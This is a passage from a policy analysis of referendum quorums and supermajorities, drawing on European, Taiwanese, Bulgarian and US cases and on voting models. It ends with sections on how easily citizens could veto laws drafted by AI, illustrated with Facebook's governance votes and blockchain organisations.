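| Ireland | A majority of the Senate and a third of the lower house, if the president agrees | One third of registered voters | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| Switzerland | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | None | More than 50% | More than 50% |

Under Article 42 of the Danish constitution, 60 of the 179 members of parliament can send a bill to the voters within three working days of its passage. The article excludes taxes, the budget and several other subjects. Opposition parties have used this power only against four laws on the ownership and use of land, which all went to a vote on one day in June 1963. Turnout was 73%. Voters rejected all four laws, with between 57% and 62% of voters, and more than 40% of the electorate, against each.

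The same 30% rule applies when a law transfers powers to an international body and parliament approves it by less than five sixths. In 1992 it applied to the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Danes rejected the treaty by 50.7% to 49.3% on a turnout of 83%, so nearly 42% of the electorate voted against it. Whenever a majority of Danish voters has opposed a law under this rule, the opponents have also met the quorum. The quorum could change the result only if turnout fell below 60%, which is rare in Denmark.

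Ireland's rule has never been tested. It covers only bills that the lower house, the Dáil, has passed against the Senate's wishes. A majority of senators and a third of the Dáil can then ask the president not to sign the bill until the people have decided. The president must agree that the bill is of great national importance, and the people can decide through a general election instead of a referendum. The prime minister appoints 11 of the 60 senators, so governments usually control the Senate anyway.

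Irish constitutional amendments, by contrast, need only a simple majority. In 2012 an amendment on children's rights passed with 58% of the vote on a turnout of 33.5%, which means about 19% of the electorate voted for it. The same number of votes against an ordinary bill would not have stopped it from becoming law. It is thus easier for Irish voters to change the constitution than to block an ordinary law. Low turnout protects an ordinary bill but favours neither side in a vote on an amendment.

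### Switzerland's veto without a quorum

Swiss citizens have been able to veto federal laws since 1874. Opponents of a law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, just under 1% of today's electorate, and a simple majority then decides. Because there is no turnout quorum, the law's supporters gain nothing if people stay at home or if the vote falls on a quiet date. The government also reserves voting days long in advance.

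Voters rarely block laws, even when a veto is easy. Opponents have challenged fewer than one in ten of the laws open to a referendum, and voters have approved more than half of the challenged laws. In *Plebiszit und pluralitäre Demokratie* (1970), the political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued that the main effect comes earlier, while a law is being written. The law's supporters listen to groups that could force a referendum, because a compromise is safer for them than a campaign.

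A veto can lead to a different law, as it did with electronic identity in Switzerland. In March 2021 about 64% of voters rejected a system that private companies would have run. As Labud and colleagues describe, concerns about privacy and democratic control led to a new version, run mostly by the state, which voters narrowly approved in 2025. The veto delayed electronic identity by several years but changed who would run it. Slovenia's quorum wouldn't have saved the first law, because about a third of the electorate voted against it.

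Maternity benefits are a less happy example. The Swiss constitution had called for maternity insurance since 1945, but voters blocked laws to introduce it in 1987 and 1999, and approved one only in 2004. Many families went without paid leave while parliament looked for a version voters would accept.

### The Dutch vote of 2016

The Netherlands used a turnout quorum in votes on new laws, which left supporters of a law unsure whether to vote for it or stay home. Under an act in force from 2015 to 2018, 300,000 voters could call an advisory referendum on a law that parliament had passed. If turnout reached 30% and a majority voted against the law, the government had to propose either repealing or confirming it.

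In April 2016 the Dutch voted on the law approving an association agreement between the European Union and Ukraine. About 2.51 million people voted against and 1.57 million for, on a turnout of 32.3%. The result was valid because turnout exceeded the quorum by roughly 293,000 voters.

To prevent a valid No, supporters of the agreement needed either more than 937,000 extra votes to outvote the opponents or about 293,000 of their own voters, fewer than one in five, to stay at home. Some supporters did stay at home for this reason, but others thought the defeat would look even worse if they stayed away and turnout still reached 30%.

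Votes against the agreement came from 19.5% of the electorate, and blank or invalid ballots from another 0.5%. Supporters' votes therefore hurt their own side if they came from between about 10% and 19.5% of the electorate. Below that range turnout would have missed the quorum, and above it supporters would have won. The actual figure was 12.2%, so supporters would have done better to stay home. But nobody knew these numbers beforehand, and a supporter who wrongly expected a close result had good reason to vote.

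This is the no-show paradox with the sides reversed. In Italy, a turnout quorum gives people who want to keep an existing law a reason to stay at home, while in the Netherlands it gave that reason to people who wanted the new one. Under Slovenia's rule, supporters of the agreement would have had no such reason, because their votes would not have counted towards the quorum. The opponents would also have fallen about 63,000 votes short of the required fifth of the electorate.

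Because the referendum was advisory, the Dutch government could still ratify the agreement. It first obtained a decision by European leaders that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership or oblige member states to defend the country. Parliament approved the agreement in 2017. The second and last referendum under the act, on the powers of the intelligence services, took place on the day of municipal elections in March 2018. Turnout was over 51%, so supporters didn't have to worry about the quorum. No led by 49.4% to 46.5%, with the rest of the ballots blank. Parliament abolished the advisory referendum later that year.

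Supporters of direct democracy in the Netherlands have long wanted a binding veto, known there as a corrective referendum. An amendment to allow one failed by a single vote in the Senate in 1999. Another failed in 2022, when it missed the two-thirds majority that constitutional changes need in their second round, and the Socialist Party introduced a new bill the same year. The proposals use an approval quorum, so voters can block a law only if a majority votes against it and that majority makes up at least a set share of the electorate, which was 30% in the 1999 amendment.

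That design removes the dilemma of 2016 but makes it much harder for opponents to block a law. With a 30% threshold, neither of the two Dutch votes under the 2015 act would have blocked one. About 25% of the electorate voted against the law on the intelligence services, even though municipal elections also drew people to the polls. The No vote in the 2005 referendum on a constitution for the European Union would have met the quorum easily, because 61.5% voted No on a turnout of 63%, or about 39% of the electorate.

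### The case for an easy veto

A parliamentary majority doesn't always have public support on a particular issue. People vote for a party because of its position on health or taxes, but may dislike what it does with the courts or the public broadcaster. An easy veto lets them reject one decision without waiting for an election or bringing down a government they otherwise support.

A mistaken veto also does less harm than many other mistaken decisions, because the old law stays in force and parliament can try again. In Slovenia, parliament must wait a year before passing a law that contradicts the result. That delay can hurt when prices are rising or debts are due. After the December vote, Janša complained that the government could not take some measures against the cost of living, according to primorski.eu's *Zavrnjen ključni zakon slovenske vlade* (2026). But a year is short compared with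 the life of most laws.

In Slovenia, for example, after voters rejected a pension reform in 2011, a new government negotiated another version with the unions, and parliament passed it in December 2012 without a referendum. The delay of about a year and a half was serious because it came during a financial crisis, but the country got a reform that the unions were willing to accept.

A quorum also gives a government a reason to want low turnout. Slovenia voted on its law on waters in July 2021, during the summer holidays. The date didn't help the government, because 46% of the electorate voted and 87% of them opposed the law, but it might have helped on a subject that drew less interest. Without a quorum, a holiday vote helps a government only if it keeps more opponents than supporters at home.

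### The case for a hard veto

Elected representatives have already debated and passed the law, usually with some compromise, but a few per cent of the electorate can be enough to force a vote on it. If 11% of the electorate can then overturn the law, as in Slovenia in 2010, a small, motivated group can undo the work of a parliament that most people helped to elect.

A hard veto also gives abstention a fairly sensible meaning. People who stay at home may be content to leave the matter to parliament, so counting them as accepting the law seems at least as reasonable as ignoring them. This argument is weaker for an ordinary approval quorum on a citizens' proposal, because no elected body has yet approved the change. It is also weaker when parliament has passed something that its members never mentioned at the election, or when people stay away because the vote falls at an inconvenient time.

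Broad laws cause a further problem, because people can reject a package for different reasons. Suppose a law has three parts, and a different 20% of voters strongly objects to each. The other 40% like all of it. Each part has 80% support, but if everyone with an objection votes against the law, 60% reject it. Something like this may have happened in Slovenia in December 2026, although the unions' campaign concentrated on social protection and many opponents probably disliked most of the law. A quorum does little to fix this. At the turnout of that vote, a higher quorum would equally have protected a package that people truly disliked. Separate votes on each subject, or separate bills, would be a better remedy.

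People also defend making new laws hard to veto as a way to protect minorities, since these laws sometimes give rights to people who lack them. Slovenia's referendums offer only limited support for this argument. A 20% quorum would have saved the Family Code in 2012, but it didn't save same-sex marriage in 2015. It wouldn't have helped the "erased" either, thousands of residents whom Slovenia had struck from its register in 1992. In 2004 almost 95% of those voting rejected a law to restore their status, on a turnout of about 31%, so nearly 30% of the electorate voted against it.

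Courts did more for both groups. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Slovenia had violated the rights of the erased, and Slovenia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2022 that same-sex couples must be able to marry. The 2013 reform bars referendums on laws that correct a breach of the constitution. This rule would probably have prevented the 2004 vote, but it did not prevent the 2015 vote because no court had yet found a breach.

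## How high should a threshold be?

In Herrera and Mattozzi's model of two campaigning parties, a legislature that wants 40% of the electorate to care about a question can safely set a turnout quorum of at most about 12%. A higher quorum gives the status quo party a reason not to campaign on some questions that would otherwise have drawn 40% turnout, which is how the quorum paradox arises.

### Correcting a turnout quorum

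To find the safe limit, take a question just important enough to reach the target turnout *t* without a quorum. Each party spends *x*, which brings out a share *t* of its supporters, and winning is worth *B* to either of them. As before, *w* is the share of the electorate that supports reform, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The status quo party can do one of two things:

- If it campaigns, it wins half the time, so its expected payoff is *B*/2 − *x*.
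- If it does nothing, only reform supporters vote and turnout is *w* × *t*. The proposal misses the quorum *q* whenever *w* is below *q*/*t*, so the party wins with probability *q*/*t* and its expected payoff is *B* × *q*/*t*.

The party keeps campaigning as long as the first payoff is at least as large as the second. The highest safe quorum makes them equal:

*q* = *t* × (1/2 − *x*/*B*).

Campaigning always costs something, so this is less than half the target.

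In the numerical example, spending *x* brings out a share 1 − e^(−*x*) of a party's supporters, so reaching a turnout of *t* costs −ln(1 − *t*). At that level, a little more spending raises a party's chance of winning at a rate of (1 − *t*)/(4*t*). The parties stop there only if the gain just covers the cost, which means that *B* = 4*t*/(1 − *t*). Putting both into the formula gives

*q* = [2*t* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *t*)] / 4.

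| Target turnout | Highest safe quorum | If 30% of each side always votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 34% |
| 50% | 16% | 38% |
| 60% | 21% | 42% |
| 80% | 32% | 51% |

The last column allows for habitual voters, who make a boycott harder. The safe quorum then lies a little below the midpoint between their turnout and the target. Real electorates are probably closer to this case, so the 12% figure is a poor guide for any particular country.

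Avoiding the paradox is also a modest aim, because the corrected quorum no longer ruins contests that people care about but still doesn't stop most low-interest proposals. If a question would have drawn 30% turnout without a quorum and the legislature adopts the corrected quorum of 12%, the status quo party stays silent, expected turnout falls to 18%, and the proposal's chance of passing rises from 50% to 66%. Only questions that would have drawn less than about 12% anyway are certain to fail, because the reform party gives up on them.

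Herrera and Mattozzi suggest that a country wanting to favour existing policy might do better to make referendums harder to call. Opponents can't defeat a signature requirement by staying at home. But signatures show only that a campaign has found some supporters, and a rich campaign can pay people to collect them.

### Can a quorum match what everyone wants?

A more ambitious aim is for the result to match what a majority of the whole electorate wants. *Ensuring a Representative Referendum Outcome* (Zwart, 2010) shows that a turnout quorum can achieve this in theory.

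Suppose that 60% of a proposal's supporters vote but only 30% of its opponents do. Under simple majority rule, the proposal passes if more than a third of the electorate supports it. But turnout rises with support, from 30% if nobody is in favour to 60% if everyone is, and it is 45% if the electorate is evenly divided. A 45% quorum therefore lets the proposal pass only if at least half the electorate supports it.

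This works only if the legislature knows both voting rates in advance. If 50% of supporters vote instead of 60%, the same quorum requires 75% support. The quorum may also change these rates, since it gives opponents a reason to stay at home. Zwart concludes that the necessary assumptions make the idea unrealistic in practice. There can also be a second equilibrium in which the proposal always fails.

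Zwart finds that when the right quorum is unknown, setting it too high generally does more harm than setting it too low. In the example, having no quorum leads to mistakes only when support is between a third and a half, because a majority of voters must still vote Yes. A 60% quorum defeats every proposal that isn't unanimous.

### Is some quorum better than none?

*Participation quorum when voting is costly* (Matveenko, Valei and Vorobyev, 2022) is more favourable to quorums. The three economists modelled individual voters, solving the model exactly for three voters and calculating results for larger groups. In the model, a stricter turnout quorum raises turnout when the existing policy has little support and lowers it when the policy has a lot. The best quorum therefore depends on how popular the proposal is. The economists report that having no quorum was never the best choice in the model.

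This conclusion assumes that the quorum can change with each proposal's popularity, but a legislature has to choose one quorum for many votes without knowing how popular the proposals will be. Matveenko and colleagues say that a quorum near half the number of voters, or no quorum, may then be reasonable because these choices limit the harm in the worst case. In their later comparison of the two rules, they prefer an approval quorum of a half to a turnout quorum of a half, but still consider having no quorum a good option.

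Their measure of harm also includes the effort of voting. Suppose eight people want a change and two oppose it, and for each person the effort of voting is a tenth as large as the benefit of winning. If all ten vote, the change passes. If a quorum leads the two opponents to stay at home and five supporters vote, the change still passes with half the total effort, so the boycott is an improvement on this measure. That may make sense for a committee, but few legislatures adopt a quorum to spare the losing side the effort of voting. And in a country where 45% vote, an approval quorum of half the electorate would defeat every proposal.

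Quorums do worse in other models because those models make different assumptions about who votes and what happens next. Flamand and Troumpounis (2014) study meetings of clubs and shareholders, where missing the quorum postpones the decision to another meeting. In their model, a quorum that affects behaviour but still produces an immediate decision leaves people worse off than no quorum. Matveenko and colleagues assume that voting costs are the same for everyone. If costs instead vary, and are close to zero for some people, turnout can reflect how much people care. *Linear Voting Rules* (Grüner and Tröger, 2018) describes a result by Krishna and Morgan that simple majority rule is then best in a very large electorate, provided that costs are distributed in the same way on both sides.

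Grüner and Tröger also looked for the best rule among all those that treat voters alike, and standard quorums were not on the list, except where it happens to be best for one whole side to abstain. The best rules are linear. A proposal passes if

Yes votes ≥ *g* × No votes + *d*,

where *g* is the weight of a No vote and *d* is a fixed number of votes. (The rule can also have a default in the other direction, with the fixed number working in favour of reform.) If *d* is zero, this is an ordinary majority or supermajority rule. In one example with 15 people, the best rule is to adopt reform if it gets at least two more votes than the status quo.

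A required lead, like an approval quorum, blocks proposals with few Yes votes, but it makes fewer No votes useless. Suppose Yes must lead by 100,000 votes in an electorate of 1,000,000. A proposal with fewer than 100,000 Yes votes always fails, and every No vote raises the number of Yes votes needed above that minimum. With a 15% approval quorum, the first 150,000 No votes have no effect. But the best lead depends on how strongly each side is likely to feel, and the theory gives a legislature no easy way to find that out.

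### How sure can we be what non-voters want?

Bhatt and colleagues derive both a quorum and a supermajority from this one question. As votes arrive, their planner acts once the lead is so large that the people who haven't voted probably wouldn't reverse it. If *s* people out of an electorate of *N* have voted and one side leads by *d* votes, the strength of the evidence is

(*d*²/*s*) × *N*/(*N* − *s*).

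The first part compares the lead with the variation one would expect by chance. The second part grows as fewer people remain who could change the result. For no more than a 2% risk of siding with the minority, the evidence has to reach about 4.2. In an electorate of 1,000, that means:

| Votes so far | Smallest sufficient result | Winning share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Not even 100% is enough |
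| 20 | 15 to 5 | 75% |
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 60% |
| 500 | 267 to 233 | 53.4% |
| 900 | 460 to 440 | 51.1% |

The first row is a quorum, and the others are supermajorities that shrink as turnout rises. The full rule also changes with time. Let *r* be the number of votes the planner still expects, divided by the number of people the planner expects not to have voted yet. The evidence needed on any day is 4.2 times the ratio of that day's *r* to its value on a chosen reference date. This is higher than 4.2 early on and falls to zero at the deadline, when waiting can't bring in any more votes.

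This model gives little support to a quorum in a national referendum. In an electorate of a million with 10% turnout, a Yes share of 50.4% would pass the 2% test, because chance variation is tiny when 100,000 people vote. The model can't address the serious worry, that voters differ from non-voters, because it assumes they don't.

Bhatt and colleagues tested their rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on spending and technical changes. Under Polkadot's existing rule, a proposal can pass early if its turnout and Yes share meet thresholds that decline over 28 days. The researchers collected 1,824 referendums from June 2023 to October 2025 and removed unsuitable cases. They used the earlier half of the remaining referendums to set their rule, then replayed 466 later ones to see when it would have decided them.

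| Error the planner accepts | Decisions that differed from the deadline majority | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22.0 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20.0 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15.0 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

With the 2% setting, the rule decided the median vote on day 11, after about 60% of the eventual voters had taken part. Its result differed from the majority at the deadline in eight of the 466 cases.

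The rule managed this by being very cautious early on. With the researchers' estimates of 496 possible voters and 159 expected votes, a referendum with 95 votes on day 11 would need a result of about 71 to 24. A much smaller lead would be enough if early voters were a random sample, but the researchers had to require such a large one because the first people to vote were not quite representative of those who came later.

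The test compares early voters with everyone who voted by the deadline, so it can't show what the accounts that never voted wanted. It also counts each account once, whereas Polkadot gives more weight to people with more tokens, and the two methods give different results in about 17% of referendums. People might also behave differently under the new rule. For example, a minority could hold back its votes until the required lead had shrunk and then try to close the vote in its own favour.

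Bhatt and colleagues suggest inviting randomly chosen groups to vote in turn, so that the order of voting is unrelated to people's opinions. Bognar, Börgers and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2015), in *An optimal voting procedure when voting is costly*, had earlier studied voting in stages, where later voters take part only if the earlier votes have not decided the outcome. A random first group would also help with the problem of non-voters, but only if nearly everyone in it voted.

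### An example with 45% turnout

A hypothetical region has 1,000,000 registered voters, of whom 45% usually vote in a referendum. This turnout is slightly higher than the 40% average that Heyne and Leininger's *How Representative are Referendums?* reports for Swiss referendums between 1981 and 1999. The region is considering an approval quorum of 15%, an approval quorum of 25%, or a 55% supermajority.

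| Vote | Yes | No | 15% approval quorum | 25% approval quorum | 55% supermajority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual turnout, 60% Yes | 270,000 | 180,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Usual turnout, 54% Yes | 243,000 | 207,000 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Dull subject, 30% turnout, 70% Yes | 210,000 | 90,000 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Very dull subject, 12% turnout, 80% Yes | 96,000 | 24,000 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
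| Heated subject, 65% turnout, 52% Yes | 338,000 | 312,000 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

At the usual turnout, the 25% quorum requires 250,000 Yes votes and the 55% supermajority requires 247,500, so the two rules are almost the same. They differ when turnout changes, and the quorum then seems to pass the wrong proposal. It blocks the dull one, which won by more than two to one, and passes the heated one, which split the region almost in half.

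An approval quorum has no effect once turnout reaches twice its level. If the region doesn't want the quorum to decide ordinary votes, it should set it well below 22.5%, which is half the usual turnout. A 15% quorum can affect the result only when turnout is under 30%, so turnout would have to fall by a third before the quorum mattered. The 25% quorum can already affect the result at the usual turnout.

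The choice also depends on how different non-voters might be from voters. By the earlier formula, a Yes share of 55% at 45% turnout still reflects the majority if support among non-voters is up to about 9 percentage points lower than among voters. At the same turnout, the 15% quorum allows for no gap, because a bare majority is enough to pass the proposal. A region could estimate the gap by surveying non-voters after a few referendums, which would be a better basis for a supermajority than copying a round number from elsewhere.

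For ordinary laws, the 15% quorum looks like the best of the three. It stops 96,000 people from deciding for a million, and otherwise leaves the result to the majority. The Venice Commission would advise against even this quorum except on fundamental constitutional questions, but following its advice would occasionally produce a result like the one in the fourth row. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the region could require a 55% majority and keep the 15% quorum. The quorum would then affect the result only when turnout was below about 27%.

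### Tying the threshold to the last election

The 15% quorum suits a region where 45% vote, but turnout may change. Italy's quorum became much harder to meet as election turnout fell. A relative quorum, set as a percentage of the number of people who voted in an election, adjusts automatically as turnout changes. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010) list approval quorums of this kind in Massachusetts (30%), Mississippi (40%) and Wyoming (50%).

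A slightly lower threshold would have made the results of Bulgaria's November 2016 referendum binding. Bulgarians voted on whether to elect members of parliament by majority vote in two rounds, make voting compulsory, and cut the state subsidy for political parties. The results would be binding only if at least as many people voted as at the 2014 parliamentary election. All three proposals won clear majorities, but the turnout of 3,488,484 was about 12,000 too low.

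Turnout was 50.8% of registered voters, so the proposals would have met an ordinary 50% quorum with some 56,000 voters to spare. They would also have met a 25% approval quorum, since between 31% and 37% of the electorate voted for each. Slavi Trifonov, the television presenter who had started the campaign, said officials had wrongly excluded more than 12,000 ballots because they weren't in envelopes. Parliament had to debate the proposals because more than a fifth of the electorate had voted for them, but it rejected all three.

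Requiring referendum turnout to match turnout at a parliamentary election sets a very high threshold, because referendum turnout is usually far lower. Bulgaria's proposals came so close to meeting it partly because the vote was held on the same day as a presidential election. Like other turnout quorums, a relative quorum also has the flaw that No votes help to meet it.

A relative approval quorum avoids that flaw. In the example region, if 45% also vote in elections, the law could require Yes votes equal to a third of the votes cast at the last election, which is 150,000. If election turnout later fell to 36%, the requirement would fall to 120,000. However, an unusually exciting or dull election changes the threshold for reasons unrelated to the proposal. Averaging the votes cast at the last two or three elections would reduce this problem.

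### Choosing the date

Whoever chooses the date of a referendum can change the effect of a quorum without changing the law. Suppose 45% of the region's voters take part in elections, but 29% vote in a referendum held on a separate day. With a 25% approval quorum, a proposal needs 86% of the vote on a separate day and 56% on election day. With a 15% quorum, it needs 52% on a separate day and a bare majority on election day. A 55% supermajority rule requires 55% of the vote on either date.

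A high quorum therefore gives a government that opposes a citizens' proposal a strong reason to hold the vote on a day with no other election. In Taiwan, seven proposals passed alongside local elections in 2018, while the 2025 nuclear proposal failed without a nationwide election to raise turnout. The law could remove this choice by sending every qualifying proposal to the next general election or to voting days fixed years ahead.

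Holding referendums on election days also has disadvantages. Candidates take up most of the public's attention, and parties may turn the referendum into part of their own campaigns, as Poland's government did in 2023. A proposal might also have to wait years for the next election. Fixed referendum days with a low approval quorum avoid most of these problems, but turnout is lower.

### Who may change the threshold?

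Florida's voters approved the 60% requirement in 2006 with 57.8% of the vote, which would have been too little under the new rule. Repealing it by amendment would now take 60%, so just over 40% of voters could block repeal, a smaller share than the 42.2% who opposed the rule in 2006.

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson ask which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to replace them. They describe a constitution as a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the rules. A constitution is self-stable if people wouldn't vote to replace it under its rule for changes. They prove that every society has some self-stable constitution, but that many have none that uses the same rule for both purposes.

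San Marino's 25% approval quorum was not self-stable, because voters abolished it in 2016 in a referendum that met the quorum. Simple majority rule was not self-stable in Florida in 2006. But a rule can also last because it is nearly impossible to remove. If changing a threshold required unanimity, even a terrible one would be stable.

A fair test for a new threshold is whether the vote to adopt it meets that threshold. Florida's 60% rule would have failed. If a threshold passes this test, it is reasonable to require the same majority to repeal it, since repeal is then as hard as adoption. If a simple majority could repeal a supermajority rule, the rule would do little more than delay that majority, which could remove the threshold at one vote and pass its proposal at the next.

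There should also be a rule about when a new threshold takes effect. Ohio's legislature tried to raise the threshold shortly before the vote on abortion rights, and Colombia's congress lowered its threshold for the vote on the peace agreement. In both cases, legislators knew which proposal the change would affect. They would find it harder to guess whom a new threshold would help if it applied only to proposals that began after the next election.

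## How easily could citizens block policy drafted by AI?

Suppose a government lets AI systems draft its laws and regulations, while citizens keep the right to contest or reject the drafts. Citizens' control then depends largely on what happens when few people vote on a draft.

The idea of control through objection owes a lot to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000) that elections are only half of democracy. Elections give citizens a role like an author's, but citizens also need to be editors, able to challenge the policies a government produces. *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004) links these roles to two kinds of mistake. Elections help to correct a government that overlooks a policy that would serve the public, while contestation is needed when it adopts one that doesn't. A veto over AI drafts deals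 only with the second mistake, because citizens could strike out a bad law but couldn't get the system to write one they wanted.

Pettit wasn't recommending referendums, however. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) treats government by plebiscite as infeasible and hostile to deliberation. Pettit wants people to contest decisions mainly through courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and consultation, where one person with a good argument can win. A popular veto needs many votes, so it doesn't help a small group with a just complaint.

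*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws on Pettit's view that citizens should share equally in controlling the state, and argues that even a very sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace voting. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out practical conditions for contestation: people must know that they can object and how, the AI provider must not control which cases reviewers may hear, reviewers need access to the record, and a successful objection must lead to a remedy. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), based on interviews with civil servants who work with AI in a large European city, concludes that carrying out policy through AI had weakened the usual checks by representatives, courts and the public, and that direct participation could only partly restore them.

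A workable threshold belongs with those practical conditions, since a right to object means little if nobody can gather enough objections.

### Where does AI already draft laws?

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a ChatGPT-written ordinance on replacing water meters. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* calls it the first enacted law known to be written by AI, and criticises the councillor responsible for not disclosing ChatGPT's role before the vote.

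The United Arab Emirates expects AI to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, according to The Express Tribune, and IE University says Albania's government is also handing some drafting work to AI. In the United States, congressional staff now routinely use Claude and ChatGPT for bills, according to reports cited in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). A person who has advised the House's drafting office said its lawyers spend longer fixing these bills than they would writing them from scratch. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that federal agencies are experimenting with AI too, and that former officials warn courts may overturn the resulting rules.

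None of these texts is known to have faced a popular vote. Californians may vote on AI drafting in general before they vote on any text drafted by AI. State assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment in December 2026 that would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), the amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and then the voters' approval. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had made the decisions.

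### One vote under two defaults

Suppose an AI system proposes a new law in a region of 1,000,000 voters. Turnout is 30% and 55% vote No, so there are 165,000 No votes and 135,000 Yes votes. If the law needs majority approval to take effect, it fails. Under Slovenia's rule, voters block a law only if a majority votes No and the No votes reach 20% of the electorate. The law would then take effect, because the No votes make up only 16.5% of the electorate, 35,000 too few.

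The table adds the opposite result and the case in which nobody votes.

| Rule | 165,000 No, 135,000 Yes | 135,000 No, 165,000 Yes | Nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs approval, simple majority | Old law | New law | Old law |
| Needs approval, 20% approval quorum | Old law | Old law | Old law |
| Stands unless vetoed, simple majority | Old law | New law | New law |
| Stands unless vetoed, 20% quorum on the veto | New law | New law | New law |

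Under a simple majority, the default matters only if nobody votes or the vote is tied. With a 20% quorum, the default wins if turnout is too low to meet it, whichever side is ahead. The threshold determines how strongly the rule favors the default, so the same 20% threshold can make AI policy hard to adopt if the default is rejection, or hard to stop if the default is adoption.

The last column may matter most for AI, because drafting could become so fast that most proposals never get a vote. If a system produces 500 measures a year and citizens can organise campaigns about ten of them, the other 490 wait where measures need approval but take effect where they stand unless vetoed, even if vetoes have no turnout quorum. The House drafting office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, almost three times as many as members introduced. Its 78 attorneys are already struggling with the AI-drafted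 ones, and ordinary voters have much less time to read bills.

### Facebook's 30% rule

Facebook let users vote on its rules, but turnout never came close to the quorum. In 2009, after a protest over its terms of service, the company promised votes on future changes that drew at least 7,000 comments, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS* (2009). A result was binding only if 30% of active users took part.

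| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Turnout | Share for the new rules | Votes needed for a binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | Nearly 75% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 13% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 12% | 300 million |

Facebook adopted the new rules all three times. In 2009, when users backed them, the company said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012, most voters wanted to keep the old rules, and Facebook treated the result as advisory, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. It did the same in December, when the changes included abolishing the votes. In practice, the default was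 whatever Facebook preferred, so the quorum made a difference only when users disagreed with the company.

Ortutay reported in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009) that Facebook would consider lowering the turnout threshold. It hadn't done so by June 2012, when Elliot Schrage, a vice president, wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the process was unchanged. By then, user growth had more than quadrupled the number of votes needed. Researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

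Facebook had a case. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage pointed out that the company had advertised the December vote by email and in users' news feeds, and had changed the text after comments from users and talks with regulators. A vote by fewer than one user in a thousand is also a poor guide to what a billion people want. But with a quorum roughly 450 times the actual turnout, the vote would have fallen short whether or not users minded the change. Even a 1% quorum would have required 10 million votes, about 15 times as many as Facebook received. In a group that large, a survey of randomly chosen users would have shown much more about what users wanted.

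### Blockchain organisations where silence means consent

Blockchain organisations usually give more votes to members who hold more digital tokens, as Polkadot does, and few members take part. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research that found average participation of 6.3%, with the top tenth of voters controlling 76.2% of the voting power. Some of these organisations have responded by letting proposals pass unless enough members object.

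Lido's users pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network. Under its *Guide to Easy Track*, a routine proposal, such as a grant, passes unless holders of 0.5% of all Lido's governance tokens object within 72 hours. The objectors don't need to be a majority, so this is a rejection quorum. Lido introduced it because minor proposals, which often had consensus already, had trouble getting enough attention to pass. Lido also limits members to 20 open proposals at a time, and this limit would be more useful if AI drafted proposals.

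In the example region, 0.5% of the electorate would be 5,000 people, compared with the 200,000 needed under a 20% quorum. However, this comparison makes Lido's system look better than it is, because a single wealthy investor can hold 0.5% of the tokens, whereas 5,000 citizens have to coordinate.

Lido later gave a separate veto to the users whose cryptocurrency is at stake, who otherwise can't vote on proposals. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* explains that they object by locking up their holdings. If they lock up 1% of the total, the proposal waits at least five days, and longer as more people join. At 10%, it is frozen. This improves on a single threshold because a small group can delay a proposal to give others time to notice a problem, and because people show they care by locking up their holdings.

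Optimism, another blockchain organisation, is closer to AI drafting with a popular veto. Developers write software upgrades, an expert board approves them, and any of four groups of members can veto the result (Cuesta Cañada, 2025, *Governance in Season 8*). A veto needs fewer votes when more of the groups object. The developers have influence because they write the proposals, and voting is meant to hold them to account, much as Pettit's editors would. Elections and operating budgets still need active approval. Optimism's *FAQs* ask members to vote once or twice a year and to use the veto "only as needed".

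People write most of the proposals at Lido and Optimism, so neither is a test of AI drafting. But AI tools for both drafting and voting have started to appear elsewhere. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes software agents that draft and submit proposals, and others that vote for token holders under preset rules. DeGov (2025), a voting platform, offers an AI delegate that reads proposals and votes before the deadline for members who have given it their voting power. In *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, its makers list two organisations that use it. There seems to be no study yet of how such delegates behave where not voting counts as consent.

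### Cheaper campaigns

A campaign against an AI-drafted law could use AI to explain the law, find people likely to oppose it and translate leaflets. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys tools that group citizens' ideas, translate them and help people write proposals. The existence of these tools doesn't show that they would increase referendum turnout, so what follows is inference.

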